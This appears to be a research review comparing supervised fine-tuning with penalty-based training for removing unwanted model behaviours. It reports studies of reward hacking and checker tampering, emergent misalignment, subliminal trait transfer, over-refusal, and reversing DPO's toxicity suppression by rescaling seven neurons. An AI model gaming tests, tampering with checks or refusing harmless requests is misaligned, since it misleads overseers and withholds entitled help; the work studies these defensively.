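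These findings are better evidence for using both methods than for ranking one above the other. Comparisons across papers are also unreliable here. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) does not use TruthRL's published gains as a benchmark for its own runs, because the data and training settings differ.

### Errors in describing images

Models that answer questions about images often mention objects that are not there. For these models, DPO tends to work better than further SFT on correct descriptions. In the 2025 conference paper *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues attribute this advantage to the rejected answers, which SFT leaves out.

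To test the idea, they put the information from the rejected answers into an SFT dataset. For longer descriptions, GPT-4 compared the rejected answer with the correct one, identified the mistakes, and wrote new questions and answers about them. If the model had mistaken a travel book for a recipe book, the new questions would be whether it is a travel book (yes) and whether it is a recipe book (no). Their method, nSFT, trains the model on these pairs with the ordinary SFT loss, so it doesn't penalise any answer directly.

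The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 examples from each of three datasets. The table shows the total change in score across three tests for false image descriptions.

| Training | OCRVQA | TextCaps | LLaVA-150k |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on correct answers | −1.6 | +2.4 | +5.1 |
| DPO, range of three variants | +0.6 to +8.7 | +3.9 to +7.8 | +1.3 to +9.6 |
| nSFT | +8.9 | +9.9 | +11.8 |

A model can evidently benefit from its errors without being penalised for them if someone turns them into corrections. Leaving out the original correct descriptions made little difference to nSFT, so most of its gain came from the corrections. But nSFT had an advantage in the comparison, because GPT-4 contributed knowledge that the DPO runs did not receive. The results therefore do not establish that rejected answers explain all of DPO's advantage over SFT.

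SFT also did worse partly because it moved the model away from its starting point. On a test of reading text in images, further SFT lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 56.6%. With a constraint, much like self-distillation, that limited this drift, accuracy was 57.8%.

DPO did do better than nSFT on the worst answers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 score accuracy from 0 to 10 and averaged the ten lowest scores on each dataset. On TextCaps, this average was 0.40 before training, 0.70 after nSFT, and 1.13 and 1.72 after two variants of DPO. Ten answers are a small sample, but the difference would matter to a developer whose main concern is rare, serious failures.

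Near-misses can also appear in the question. In *FINER*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) ask models about details such as a car's chrome bumper when the bumper in the image is yellow. They trained four models with DPO on up to 160,000 such examples, including questions whose details were correct. A model scored a point only if it answered both the true and the false version of a question correctly, so always answering "no" would earn no points. On questions about several relations between objects, the score of the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 rose from 47.0% to 71.2%. The comparison is with the model before DPO, so the gain includes anything it learned from the accepted answers. Still, DPO can work on near-misses, although it collapsed on code. One likely reason is that the accepted and rejected answers here begin with opposite words, "yes" and "no", whereas those in the code pairs were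 almost identical.

### Misread negation

When asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", a model may well answer "Madrid". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that eight recent models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of such cases. These questions suit a comparison of training methods because each has one known wrong answer and very many acceptable ones.

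The researchers trained Gemma 3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, on about 15,000 negated questions. SFT raised the probability of an answer borrowed from another question of the same type, such as a different capital. Unlikelihood training penalised the original answer without promoting a replacement. DPO trained the model to prefer the borrowed answer to the original one. All the methods also included a term that kept answers to ordinary questions unchanged.

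The table gives results in percent on five benchmarks that the training did not use. The third column is the product of the first two, which is the share of questions for which the model switched to an answer of the right kind, such as another city. Variety is 100 minus the share of the most common answer to each type of question.

| Training | Answer changed | Right kind, if changed | Changed to the right kind | Variety | General ability |
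|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 96.6 | 45 | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| SFT | 86.5 | 99.1 | 86 | 39.1 | 77.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 89.4 | 57.7 | 52 | 84.5 | 78.0 |
| DPO | 99.2 | 52.6 | 52 | 83.7 | 77.4 |
| ALiT | 85.0 | 97.6 | 83 | 76.3 | 77.7 |

The penalties almost eliminated the repeated answer, but the model often gave the wrong kind of answer instead. Penalising "Madrid" probably made other cities less likely too, through the shared weights. An answer that is not a city is still strictly true, so the model could satisfy the loss without giving a useful reply.

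After SFT, the model gave the right kind of answer but repeated the same few. On new questions from the dataset used in training, the variety of its answers was only 8%, meaning that one answer made up 92% of the replies to a typical type of question. This repetition also caused errors, since a model whose most common alternative is Paris will fail when asked for a city that is not the capital of France. When the most common alternative was also the answer to avoid, SFT reduced the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%.

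Yoon and colleagues drew the borrowed answers at random, so they were varied. A model that fits random targets well has nearly the same distribution over answers for every question of one type, so it will keep giving the same answer if it always picks the most likely one. The narrowing may therefore come partly from training on targets unrelated to the question.

ALiT, the method that Yoon and colleagues propose, uses neither a borrowed answer nor a simple penalty. It takes the change in logits that the word "not" already causes and enlarges it:

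target logits = z + β(z′ − z)

where z and z′ are the untrained model's logits for the original and the negated question. Suppose Madrid and Paris have logits of 5 and 2 for the original question, and 4 and 3.5 for the negated one. The word "not" moves them in the right direction but leaves Madrid ahead. With β = 2.4, the targets are 2.6 and 5.6, so Paris leads by as much as Madrid originally did. The method picks the smallest β that achieves this lead, up to a limit of 20, and trains the model to match the resulting probabilities. These cover the whole vocabulary, so they also specify where the probability taken from Madrid should go. None of the baselines combined SFT with the unlikelihood penalty, so it remains possible that a simpler mixture would do as well.

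ALiT relies on the model already having some grasp of negation. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that this grasp can be complete even when the model answers wrongly. Laubrock trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell true from false statements about which country a city is not in. The probes did this perfectly on all six base models tested. But when answering, the OLMo 2 base model had only about a 71% chance of favouring "true" more for a random true statement than for a random false one, a figure converted from Laubrock's sensitivity scores. For Apertus, the converted figure was about 27%, worse than guessing.

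General supervised fine-tuning raised these figures to about 99% and 100%, and later preference training and reinforcement learning added nothing. Imitation alone can therefore correct an answer when the model already represents the relevant distinction. In OLMo 3, whose base model already scored 100%, fine-tuning reduced the figure slightly, to 99.6%.

Laubrock's other experiments show that such repairs do not always generalise. Adding 2,000 correct judgements of whether a person or an AI wrote a news article improved the model's judgements of other newspaper texts and of textbook summaries. But its judgements of short chat messages became inverted, and it gave the answer "AI" more support for human messages than for AI messages. The features that mark AI writing in news sometimes mark human writing in chats, so the correct news examples had taught the model a distinction that was wrong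 for chats.

### Unsafe answers and over-refusal

A developer can easily get harmful answers from an unsafe model, while good refusals take more work. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, therefore used harmful answers as their only safety data. They trained four base models with SFT on 20,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca and added a penalty on 100 to 1,000 harmful answers.

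They compared two penalties. One is a form of the unlikelihood loss and acts only on the probability of the harmful text. The other uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, and maximises

‖ e(harmful token) − Σ p(w) e(w) ‖²

where e(w) is the embedding of token w, scaled to length one, and p(w) is its probability as the next token. This pushes the model's average prediction away from the meaning of the harmful token. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "poison" has the embedding (1, 0), "toxin" (0.98, 0.20) and "sorry" (0, 1). A model that replaces "poison" with "toxin" satisfies the first penalty completely. The second measure gives that change only 0.04, compared with 2 for a change to "sorry".

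Lu and colleagues also trained models with SFT on safe replies that a stronger model had written to harmful requests. The table shows the number of harmful replies to 518 test prompts.

| Model and number of safety examples | SFT on safe replies | Likelihood penalty | Embedding penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, 1,000 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 7B, 300 | 50 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama 7B, 100 | 80 | 55 | 5 |
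| Llama 13B, 1,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 13B, 300 | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 13B, 100 | 75 | 74 | 6 |

With 100 examples, the embedding penalty left about 1% of replies harmful, compared with about 15% after SFT on safe replies. The likelihood penalty did no better than SFT on the 13-billion-parameter model with this few examples, so the benefit depended on the form of the penalty. With 1,000 examples, the three methods differed much less.

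The embedding penalty did not reduce the quality of ordinary answers. With this penalty, a judge model chose the 7-billion-parameter model's answers over those of a fixed opponent 57.4% of the time, compared with 56.1% after SFT on the ordinary data alone. The rate was 54.5% with the likelihood penalty and 35.5% with KTO, a preference method that takes single answers labelled good or bad. KTO was also less effective at preventing harm.

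The main drawback was over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The models trained with penalties also developed this problem, even though their safety data contained no refusals. As training went on, harmful replies became rarer and needless refusals more common, and the results for both penalties and for SFT on safe replies fell along the same curve. Over-refusal seems to depend on how strongly the model has learned to avoid harm, regardless of the training method.

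Both kinds of training lacked examples of harmless requests that contain dangerous-sounding words. Lu and colleagues added 3,335 of these, with helpful replies from another model. The trained models became less safe than before, and a stronger penalty made them produce answers that were not in English. Such examples are still a sensible remedy for over-refusal, and this attempt may have failed because of the quality or number of the added replies. Preference training can also make models refuse too rarely, as when DPO on pairs of refusals made them comply more often.

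### A few good examples against broad misbehaviour

The strongest case for positive-only training comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which examines a form of misbehaviour that spreads far beyond its training data. After SFT on 6,000 examples of insecure code, GPT-4o also gave harmful or malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

The researchers then fine-tuned this misaligned model on secure code. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples, misaligned answers had fallen from more than 10% to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well, leaving 0.5%. Neither method required examples of bad answers or a list of misbehaviours to avoid.

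A few good answers were enough to correct the misaligned models because the different kinds of misbehaviour appear to share a cause. The researchers decomposed the model's internal activity into separate features and found one that is most active on text from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models misbehave less. Training on insecure code apparently strengthened a character the model had learned in pretraining, and training on good answers suppressed it again.

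The narrower fault, writing insecure code, was harder to remove. The model retrained on health advice still did so more often than the one retrained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some misbehaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The researchers say their results apply to this type of misalignment and do not imply that light fine-tuning can fix every kind. GPT-4o had also behaved well before the experiment, so the good examples were restoring its earlier behaviour.

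Harmless examples can even strengthen a fault. The same paper describes an internal version of GPT-4o, trained only to be helpful, that sometimes recommended suicide unprompted. Fine-tuning it on benign data written by people made these recommendations more common. Good examples presumably correct a fault only if they act on its cause, and a developer cannot tell whether they do from the quality of the examples alone.

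### Which behaviours suit which method

Correct examples work best when the model can already distinguish good outputs from bad ones, or can find the difference in the prompt. The code models could read the surrounding file, OLMo 2 and Apertus already represented the truth of negated statements, and GPT-4o had a well-behaved character to return to. Training then has to change which output the model favours, which correct examples do directly.

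If the model doesn't know a fact, training it on the correct answer may damage its knowledge of other facts, and penalising one wrong guess still leaves it free to make others. It is then better to teach the model to abstain, and rewards and penalties can help set when it should do so.

Penalties are more useful when bad outputs are easy to collect and a good reply could take many forms, as with harmful requests. They work less well when an acceptable reply must also meet a condition that the loss does not measure. In the negation trial, the penalties stopped the model from giving the forbidden answer, but it also stopped giving the right kind of answer. Adding correct examples or a target for the whole distribution reduces that risk.

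Unwanted behaviours that resemble harmless ones are difficult for both methods. A test that counts only bad outputs will miss over-refusal, so a developer should also test the acceptable requests that most resemble unacceptable ones. A developer who decides against penalties can still use the collected errors to choose correct examples and to decide which corrections to write.

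## Whether the behaviour is removed or only made less likely

In the trial by Lu and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a penalty gave no harmful replies to 518 test prompts. A model that replied harmfully to 0.6% of such prompts would still have about a 4% chance of giving no harmful replies in a test of that size, so the result rules out only rates above 0.6%. The result also applies only to prompts like those in the test, and the model might still misbehave under different instructions or after someone fine-tunes it again.

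Softmax gives every answer some probability, so removing a behaviour cannot mean reducing its probability to zero. *Steering RL Training* compares ways to stop models exploiting loopholes in their training tasks. It counts an intervention as successful if the model exploits the loophole no more often than a model trained without the loophole, and performs at least as well. For other behaviours, the equivalent standard is that the model behaves like one that never had the fault, including in conditions the training did not cover.

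### Honest programs that teach cheating

A filter can remove every bad output and still keep the reasoning that tends to produce bad outputs. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) demonstrated this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, where reward hacking means scoring well on a test without doing the task it is meant to measure. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems, each with a few test cases, one of which had a wrong expected result. A program could pass that test only by treating its input as a special case. In the system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's message, they told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case an input. The model did this in 28% of its solutions.

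The researchers sampled ten solutions to each problem and selected honest ones, using a judge model and then checking by hand. They then ran SFT on the resulting 146 examples. When they kept the system prompt in the examples, the model hacked less on new problems. When they left it out, the model hacked significantly more than before training, although every example ended in an honest program.

The likely cause is the reasoning that precedes each program, because SFT makes that reasoning more probable too. In half of the examples the reasoning mentions the test cases, in 32% the model states an intention to pass them, and in 20% it notes that one is wrong. For example, one problem asks for the smallest of three numbers, but a test expects 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model considers adding a condition to get around the error, but then writes a correct program.

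Made-up figures can show how such examples could increase hacking. Suppose a model reasons about the tests in 10% of its solutions and hacks in half of those, for a hack rate of 5%. Training might make it reason about the tests in 50% of its solutions but hack in only 20% of those, which would double the hack rate to 10%. A model that already reasoned about the tests in half its solutions and hacked in 80% of those would start at 40%, and the same training would lower its rate to 10%. This is consistent with what Azarbal and colleagues found when they trained other models on the same examples without the system prompt. GPT-4o hacked more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates, hacked less. Every model hacked more when trained without the prompt than with it.

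Azarbal and colleagues did not train on the programs without the reasoning, which would have tested this explanation directly. The evidence also comes from one small dataset and a multiple-choice version of it. The effect occurs only when a prompt encourages the fault while the model generates the data and is then removed for training. They think this is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

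The experiment also does not show that a penalty would have helped, because no run used one. A penalty based only on the outcome might miss the problem too, since RLVR rewards all the reasoning in an answer that passes. An imperfect filter is the more familiar danger. Wang (2026) describes Countdown-Code, a test environment in which a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checks its answer. Models learned to tamper during SFT even when only a small share of the training examples contained tampering.

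### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A trait can also pass from one model to another through data that never refer to it. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model that started from the same base model and was trained on those numbers came to prefer owls as well.

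Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, discarding any continuations that contained anything else. They fine-tuned a fresh copy on 10,000 of the remaining continuations with ordinary SFT, then asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a model told to love wolves, for different system prompts.

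| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| ChatGPT's | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |

These prompts differ only in a line such as "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", but the preference appeared mostly when the training and test prompts matched. A developer who trained with Qwen's prompt and tested with an empty one would have found 12.9% and might have concluded that almost nothing had passed to the student.

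The effect also depended on the method of training. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes each matrix of original weights W₀ and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

Here r is the rank, which is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α controls the size of the change. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, rank 8 means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The figures above are for rank 32. Transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It is still a practical danger, because commercial fine-tuning services commonly use LoRA.

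Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain the mechanism in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling a model to love cats shifts its internal activations in a roughly constant direction, whatever the task. This shift, called a steering vector, slightly changes which numbers the model writes. A student that starts from the same weights can imitate those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also changes its answers about animals. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. When they undid the shift in a trained student, more than half of the effect disappeared.

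This account also predicts which traits transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested, adding the vector to an untrained Qwen model never produced a preference for the animal, and students did not learn that preference from numbers either. Transfer also required an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, the kind used in most language-model training. With plain gradient descent, a few very large gradients outweighed the small but consistent signal.

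Different models represent the same trait in different directions, so training one model on numbers generated by another usually doesn't pass on a preference for an animal. However, *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports, with some caveats, that normal-looking text passed positive sentiment about subjects such as Catholicism and Stalin between model families. This may be because such text carries associations that many models share.

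Testing only for the teacher's exact trait can also miss part of the effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students often acquire related traits. In experiments by Nief and colleagues, students of wolf-loving teachers often named the wolverine. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that most studies use teachers that like something, so the results don't show whether a student has acquired the preference or only the concept. Either would be a side effect of clean data, but only the preference resembles an unwanted behaviour.

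The main lesson for positive-only training is that the source of the correct examples matters. If a model trains on its own unfiltered samples, written under the same prompt, the average first update is zero because the gradients cancel when weighted by the model's probabilities. The hidden signal therefore comes from a difference between the model that wrote the examples and the model being trained. Filtered samples from the current model carry less risk of passing on this signal than samples from a copy that someone has prompted or trained to misbehave, however carefully the developer filters the copy's samples.

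### Penalised text that returns

Penalising an output can also make a model retain information about it, because the model has to recognise the output in order to avoid it. Roger (2023), in *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested whether a model could later use this information. He used Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, and random passwords of 16 tokens drawn from an alphabet of 26.

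Roger first taught the model to write random passwords after the word "regular". He then used DPO to make 2,560 particular passwords less likely than random ones in that context, repeating each one 60 times so that the model memorised what to avoid. While continuing these penalties, he then trained the model to write 95% of the penalised passwords after "reverse". He never trained the model to write the remaining 5% in any context. If the model had learned only to reproduce the passwords it was trained on after "reverse", the remaining 5% should have stayed at chance level there.

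The penalised passwords became 13% more likely than chance, on average over eight runs. Roger's measure averages over tokens, so the probability per token rose from about 3.8% to 4.3%. A whole password would then be about seven times as likely as chance, but its probability would still be only around one in 10²². The experiment therefore shows that information leaked from the penalised examples, but it doesn't show that the model would ever write one of these passwords in full.

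The leak appeared only in some models, and only when the withheld passwords made up less than a quarter of the total and Roger froze half of the network. He measured it at the point in training where the withheld passwords were most likely, which biases the result upwards. But random passwords measured in the same way stayed slightly below chance, so this bias does not explain the effect.

The last stage of training matters most for interpreting the result, because it rewarded the model for reproducing nearly all the penalised passwords in a second context, and the model partly extended this to the rest. Penalties alone did not make the model reproduce them. Similarly, a model that learned to avoid certain security flaws in its own code, and then trained on writing deliberately flawed code for exercises, might use flaws it had seen only as negative examples.

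This risk applies mainly to information that the model did not already have. A model that already invents a certain function learns little new content from being penalised for it. Roger is concerned about a model that finds an exploitable bug by chance and is then trained repeatedly on that example with the lowest possible reward. The penalty could make the model memorise a rare discovery. A user who can see the model's logits might then recover the text by looking for tokens that are suspiciously unlikely. Roger recommends limiting sensitive information in training data, even in examples that always receive the lowest reward.

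### What DPO left inside a small model

Most unwanted behaviours come from pretraining, so the model could already produce them before any penalty. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied one such behaviour, writing toxic text. They used DPO to make GPT2-medium, which is older and much smaller than today's models, write less toxic text, and examined what happened to the internal source of the toxicity.

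Each layer of this model contains 4,096 neurons. Every neuron has a key, which determines the inputs that activate it, and a value, which it adds to the model's internal state when active. If x is the current state, k the key and v the value, the neuron adds

g(x · k) v

where g leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values near zero. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from the model's internal state, then searched for the neurons whose values pointed most closely in the direction it had found. Several of these values promoted swear words and insults.

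To train the model with DPO, the researchers paired ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences with toxic ones. Training lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208 and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Many small changes in earlier layers shifted the model's internal state so that it activated the toxic neurons less, but the keys and values of those neurons hardly changed.

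This effect is easy to reverse. Suppose x · k was 2 before training and the shift reduces it to 0.2, so the neuron adds very little. Multiplying the key by ten brings the product back to 2. When Lee and colleagues did this to just seven neurons, the toxicity score returned to 0.458, slightly above where it began, and predictions of ordinary text did not get worse. In this model, DPO had bypassed the source of the toxic text without removing it.

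The experiment did not test whether training on clean text alone would have removed the toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO's constraint to stay close to the reference model kept the changes small and spread out. Ordinary SFT has no such constraint, but they cite work by Jain and colleagues in which fine-tuning on artificial tasks only added a "wrapper" in the late layers. Both approaches may therefore leave earlier abilities in place, in different ways.

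Surviving neurons are also compatible with a well-learned boundary. A model needs some representation of insults to recognise them, and it could keep that representation while reliably avoiding insults. The experiment measures how easily a change to the weights can undo the training. This matters most for models whose weights are public or that customers can fine-tune. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which as few as 100 examples undid safety training.

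### Why a warning is not a penalty

Developers sometimes keep bad examples in the training text and mark them as bad. This looks like negative training to a human reader, but the loss treats it differently. Let x be a prompt, w a warning such as "the following function does not exist", and e the invented call. If SFT trains on all the text after the prompt, its loss is

− log p(w | x) − log p(e | x, w)

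Both terms fall as the text becomes more likely, so training makes the model more likely to write the invented call after the warning. Nothing in the loss lowers p(e | x), the probability of the call without the warning. A penalty acts on that probability directly.

Fine-tuning on an invented call marked with a warning can then also make the call more likely without the warning, because the two contexts share weights. Suppose the call has a probability of 0.25 in both contexts, and one shared weight adds to its logit in each. An SFT step of size 1 on the marked example raises this weight by 0.75, which raises the probability of the call without the warning to 0.41. A penalty step on the call instead lowers the weight by 0.75, and the probability falls from 0.25 to 0.14. In a real model, other weights respond to the warning, so the probability without it would change less.

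Marked examples can still be useful if the model learns to treat the two contexts differently. Decision transformers depend on this. They learn to continue sequences that begin with a stated reward, which may be low, and the user then asks for a high one. Roger points out that information could leak from the low-reward sequences if the model gives too little weight to the stated reward. The negation trial by Yoon and colleagues gives some reason for concern, since recent models often repeated their original answer when the question contained "not".

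Where the error appears in the training example matters more than how the warning is worded. If the error is in the prompt and the loss covers only a correction, SFT does not directly make the error more likely. The visual questions described earlier had this format, with a mistaken description in the prompt and a target that stated whether it was true. Slinko and colleagues similarly kept harmful steps as context but excluded them from the loss. In the reward-hacking experiment, however, the reasoning was part of the target, so SFT reinforced reasoning about special-casing even where the model went on to reject it.

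Testing whether a label works requires datasets that cover the same subject but label it differently. Anthropic built such a pair for reward hacking. In one set of fictional documents, its model Claude never hacks, and in the other it frequently does, but neither set demonstrates a hack. Comparing models trained on each set therefore separates the effect of the label from the effect of practising hacks. Measuring the effect of merely mentioning hacking would require a third model trained on documents about something else.

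### What would count as learning the boundary

Each of these experiments suggests a test that does more than count errors on familiar prompts. The table lists the result each test would need to show.

| Test | Result needed |
|---|---|
| New system prompts and new tasks | The fault is as rare as in a model trained without the opportunity to learn it |
| Filtered data from a faulty model | The fault and related traits are no more common than after training on data from a sound model |
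| Penalised outputs in a different context | They are no more likely than similar outputs that the model never saw |
| Small weight changes or further fine-tuning | The fault returns no faster than it develops in a model that never had it |
| Errors with their warnings removed | They are no more likely than after training without those errors |
| Valid outputs close to the boundary | The model still produces them as readily as before |

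The last test is needed because a model could pass all the others by refusing to answer. Passing every test would still be evidence only about the contexts and changes the researchers tried, but it would be much better evidence than a low error rate on one set of prompts.

None of these studies meets the full standard. OpenAI's use of good examples to reverse broad misbehaviour comes closest on new tasks, but some misbehaviour remained. Roger compared the withheld passwords with chance and found a leak. Lee and colleagues brought toxic behaviour back by changing the weights, but did not measure how easily the same change would make a model toxic if it had never been toxic before.

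More importantly for choosing between the methods, none of these studies tested positive-only training and penalties in the same way. A direct comparison would start with one faulty model and train two copies on the same correct answers, adding penalties on near-misses for one copy. Once both copies had the same error rate on familiar prompts, researchers would change the system prompt, try new tasks and count how many training examples it took to bring the fault back. If the penalised copy did better on these tests, that would be evidence that the penalties had taught it more about the boundary between correct and incorrect answers, rather than just lowering its error rate faster.

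## What published training recipes show

Developers rarely train two copies of a model on the same good answers and show worse answers to only one copy. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison that comes close. The Allen Institute for AI, which built the Olmo 3 models, also released their training data.

### More imitation or a contrast

The Olmo team started with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had already been through SFT. They gave one copy further SFT on new answers from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model from Alibaba. They used DPO to train another copy to prefer answers from Qwen3 32B over those from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. The table shows scores in percent.

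| Model | Average of ten tests | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo before further training | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Olmo after further SFT | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| Olmo after DPO | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Further SFT lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven and lowered three. Its largest drop was in instruction following, where it scored slightly lower than SFT.

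Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the new answers were weaker than those in the earlier SFT data, so the model had nothing to gain by imitating them. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the new answers, outscored the Olmo model on every test, so a stronger model evidently doesn't always produce better training data. The prompts may also have contributed, since most came from the data for a version of Olmo that answers without reasoning first.

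Both copies learned from off-policy answers, so on-policy data cannot explain the gap. But DPO, unlike SFT, both uses worse answers and holds the model near its starting point. Training a third copy with SFT and a similar constraint would have shown how much of the damage came from drift.

The team assumed that the larger model's answer was better and did not filter the rejected answers. Qwen3 0.6B averages 35% on the tests, so training probably penalised some correct answers.

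### Learning from two weak answers

The pairing follows an idea from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), who propose that a model can learn from the difference, or "delta", between two answers even when both are worse than what it already produces. To test this, they took a public preference dataset, removed the answers from models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better, and trained the larger Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. SFT on the preferred answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

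A simpler experiment used the number of bold headings in an answer as the measure of quality. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training, and 4.4 after SFT on answers with three headings. After DPO training to prefer three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. Training with the preference reversed gave 1.1 headings, and training on pairs where both answers had three headings gave 6.1, close to the original number. The change therefore came from the direction of the difference between the paired answers, not from DPO in general.

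SFT pulls a model towards its examples. A preference pair pushes the model from the worse answer towards the better one, and can push it past the better one. The pairs did not show how many headings would be too many, so the model learned to add headings without learning when to stop. A large gain from preference training is therefore not evidence that a model has learned the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers.

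Geng and colleagues also analyse a simple classifier, in which a model is a list of numbers and its error rate is its angle from the ideal model divided by 180°. In a made-up example, the ideal model points along (1, 0) and the student is (0.8, 0.3), with an error rate of 11%. Two weaker teachers are (0.3, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.8), with error rates of 39% and 46%. Moving the student halfway to the better teacher raises its error rate to 25%. Adding the better teacher minus the worse one, (0.2, 0), to the student instead lowers its error rate to 9%, because the teachers' shared error of 0.8 in the second number cancels out.

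Real teachers' faults do not cancel exactly, but Geng and colleagues prove that learning from the difference still works with high probability in models with many dimensions, because the remaining faults seldom align with the student's own. Their guarantee covers only a limited amount of training, since the student eventually learns the teachers' errors.

Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3, whose recipe consists of SFT, DPO and RLVR. Its developers built the DPO data by collecting answers to 271,000 prompts, mostly from strong models, and having GPT-4o score them. DPO on these pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average on eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.0. Geng and colleagues instead paired answers from Qwen 2.5 3B, labelled as preferred, with answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, labelled as rejected. DPO on their pairs raised the average to 63.4, with no judge scoring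 the answers. It also improved the model more than SFT on answers from Qwen 2.5 72B did.

Using DPO to train Tülu to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse than before DPO. The training lowered the probability of both answers in each pair, and Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both are much better than Tülu's own answers.

### What the contrast teaches

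In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains depend on contrasting right answers with wrong ones. They sampled solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems from a 4-billion-parameter model and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter one. Training the larger model to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones raised its mathematics score from about 71.1% to 73.0%. Training it to prefer one incorrect solution to another gave 71.9%, the lowest of the four combinations they tried. Even training it to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones improved on the starting score.

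Choosing correct or incorrect solutions therefore made a difference of at most 1.1 points. Lee and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the quality of the reasoning. But preferring an incorrect solution to a correct one should not favour better reasoning on average, so some of the gain may be a general effect of training, like the gains from random rewards in earlier experiments.

*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked seven sets of answer pairs, with one answer in each pair from a larger model and one from a smaller model, and found that both final answers were wrong in most cases. When exactly one was right, it was usually the larger model's, but on reasoning tasks this held for only about two-thirds of those pairs.

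A fixed pair of models also gives the student an easy shortcut. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider a feature such as bullet points, which appears in a share a of the preferred answers and a share b of the rejected ones. A guess from that feature alone identifies the preferred answer with probability

1/2 + |a − b|/2

If 90% of preferred answers and 30% of rejected ones have bullet points, guessing that the bulleted answer is the preferred one, and choosing at random when both or neither have bullets, is right 80% of the time. The student can therefore reduce much of the DPO loss by copying a stylistic habit. Curci and colleagues compared answers from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, the two models the Olmo team had used, and found that the 32B model's answer was longer in 81% of pairs.

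Training a small Olmo 2 model on answer pairs from fixed pairs of models lowered its average score by 0.1 points. Answer pairs from many models, ranked by a judge, raised it by 4.8 points. The study did not remove the shortcuts directly, but drawing answers from nine models without a judge improved the average for three of the four students tested. Geng and colleagues had matched the results of judged data using a fixed pair of models, so the result seems to depend on the student and the pair.

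The non-reasoning version of Olmo 3 scored best when DPO combined fixed-pair and judged data. It averaged 51.9 after SFT, 57.6 after DPO on fixed-pair data, 57.4 on judged data and 60.4 on both. The judged data needed bad answers to work well. When the Olmo team first updated their old dataset with stronger models, the score did not improve, probably because both answers in a pair were now good. Adding weak models and always rejecting the lowest-scoring answer raised the score by two points.

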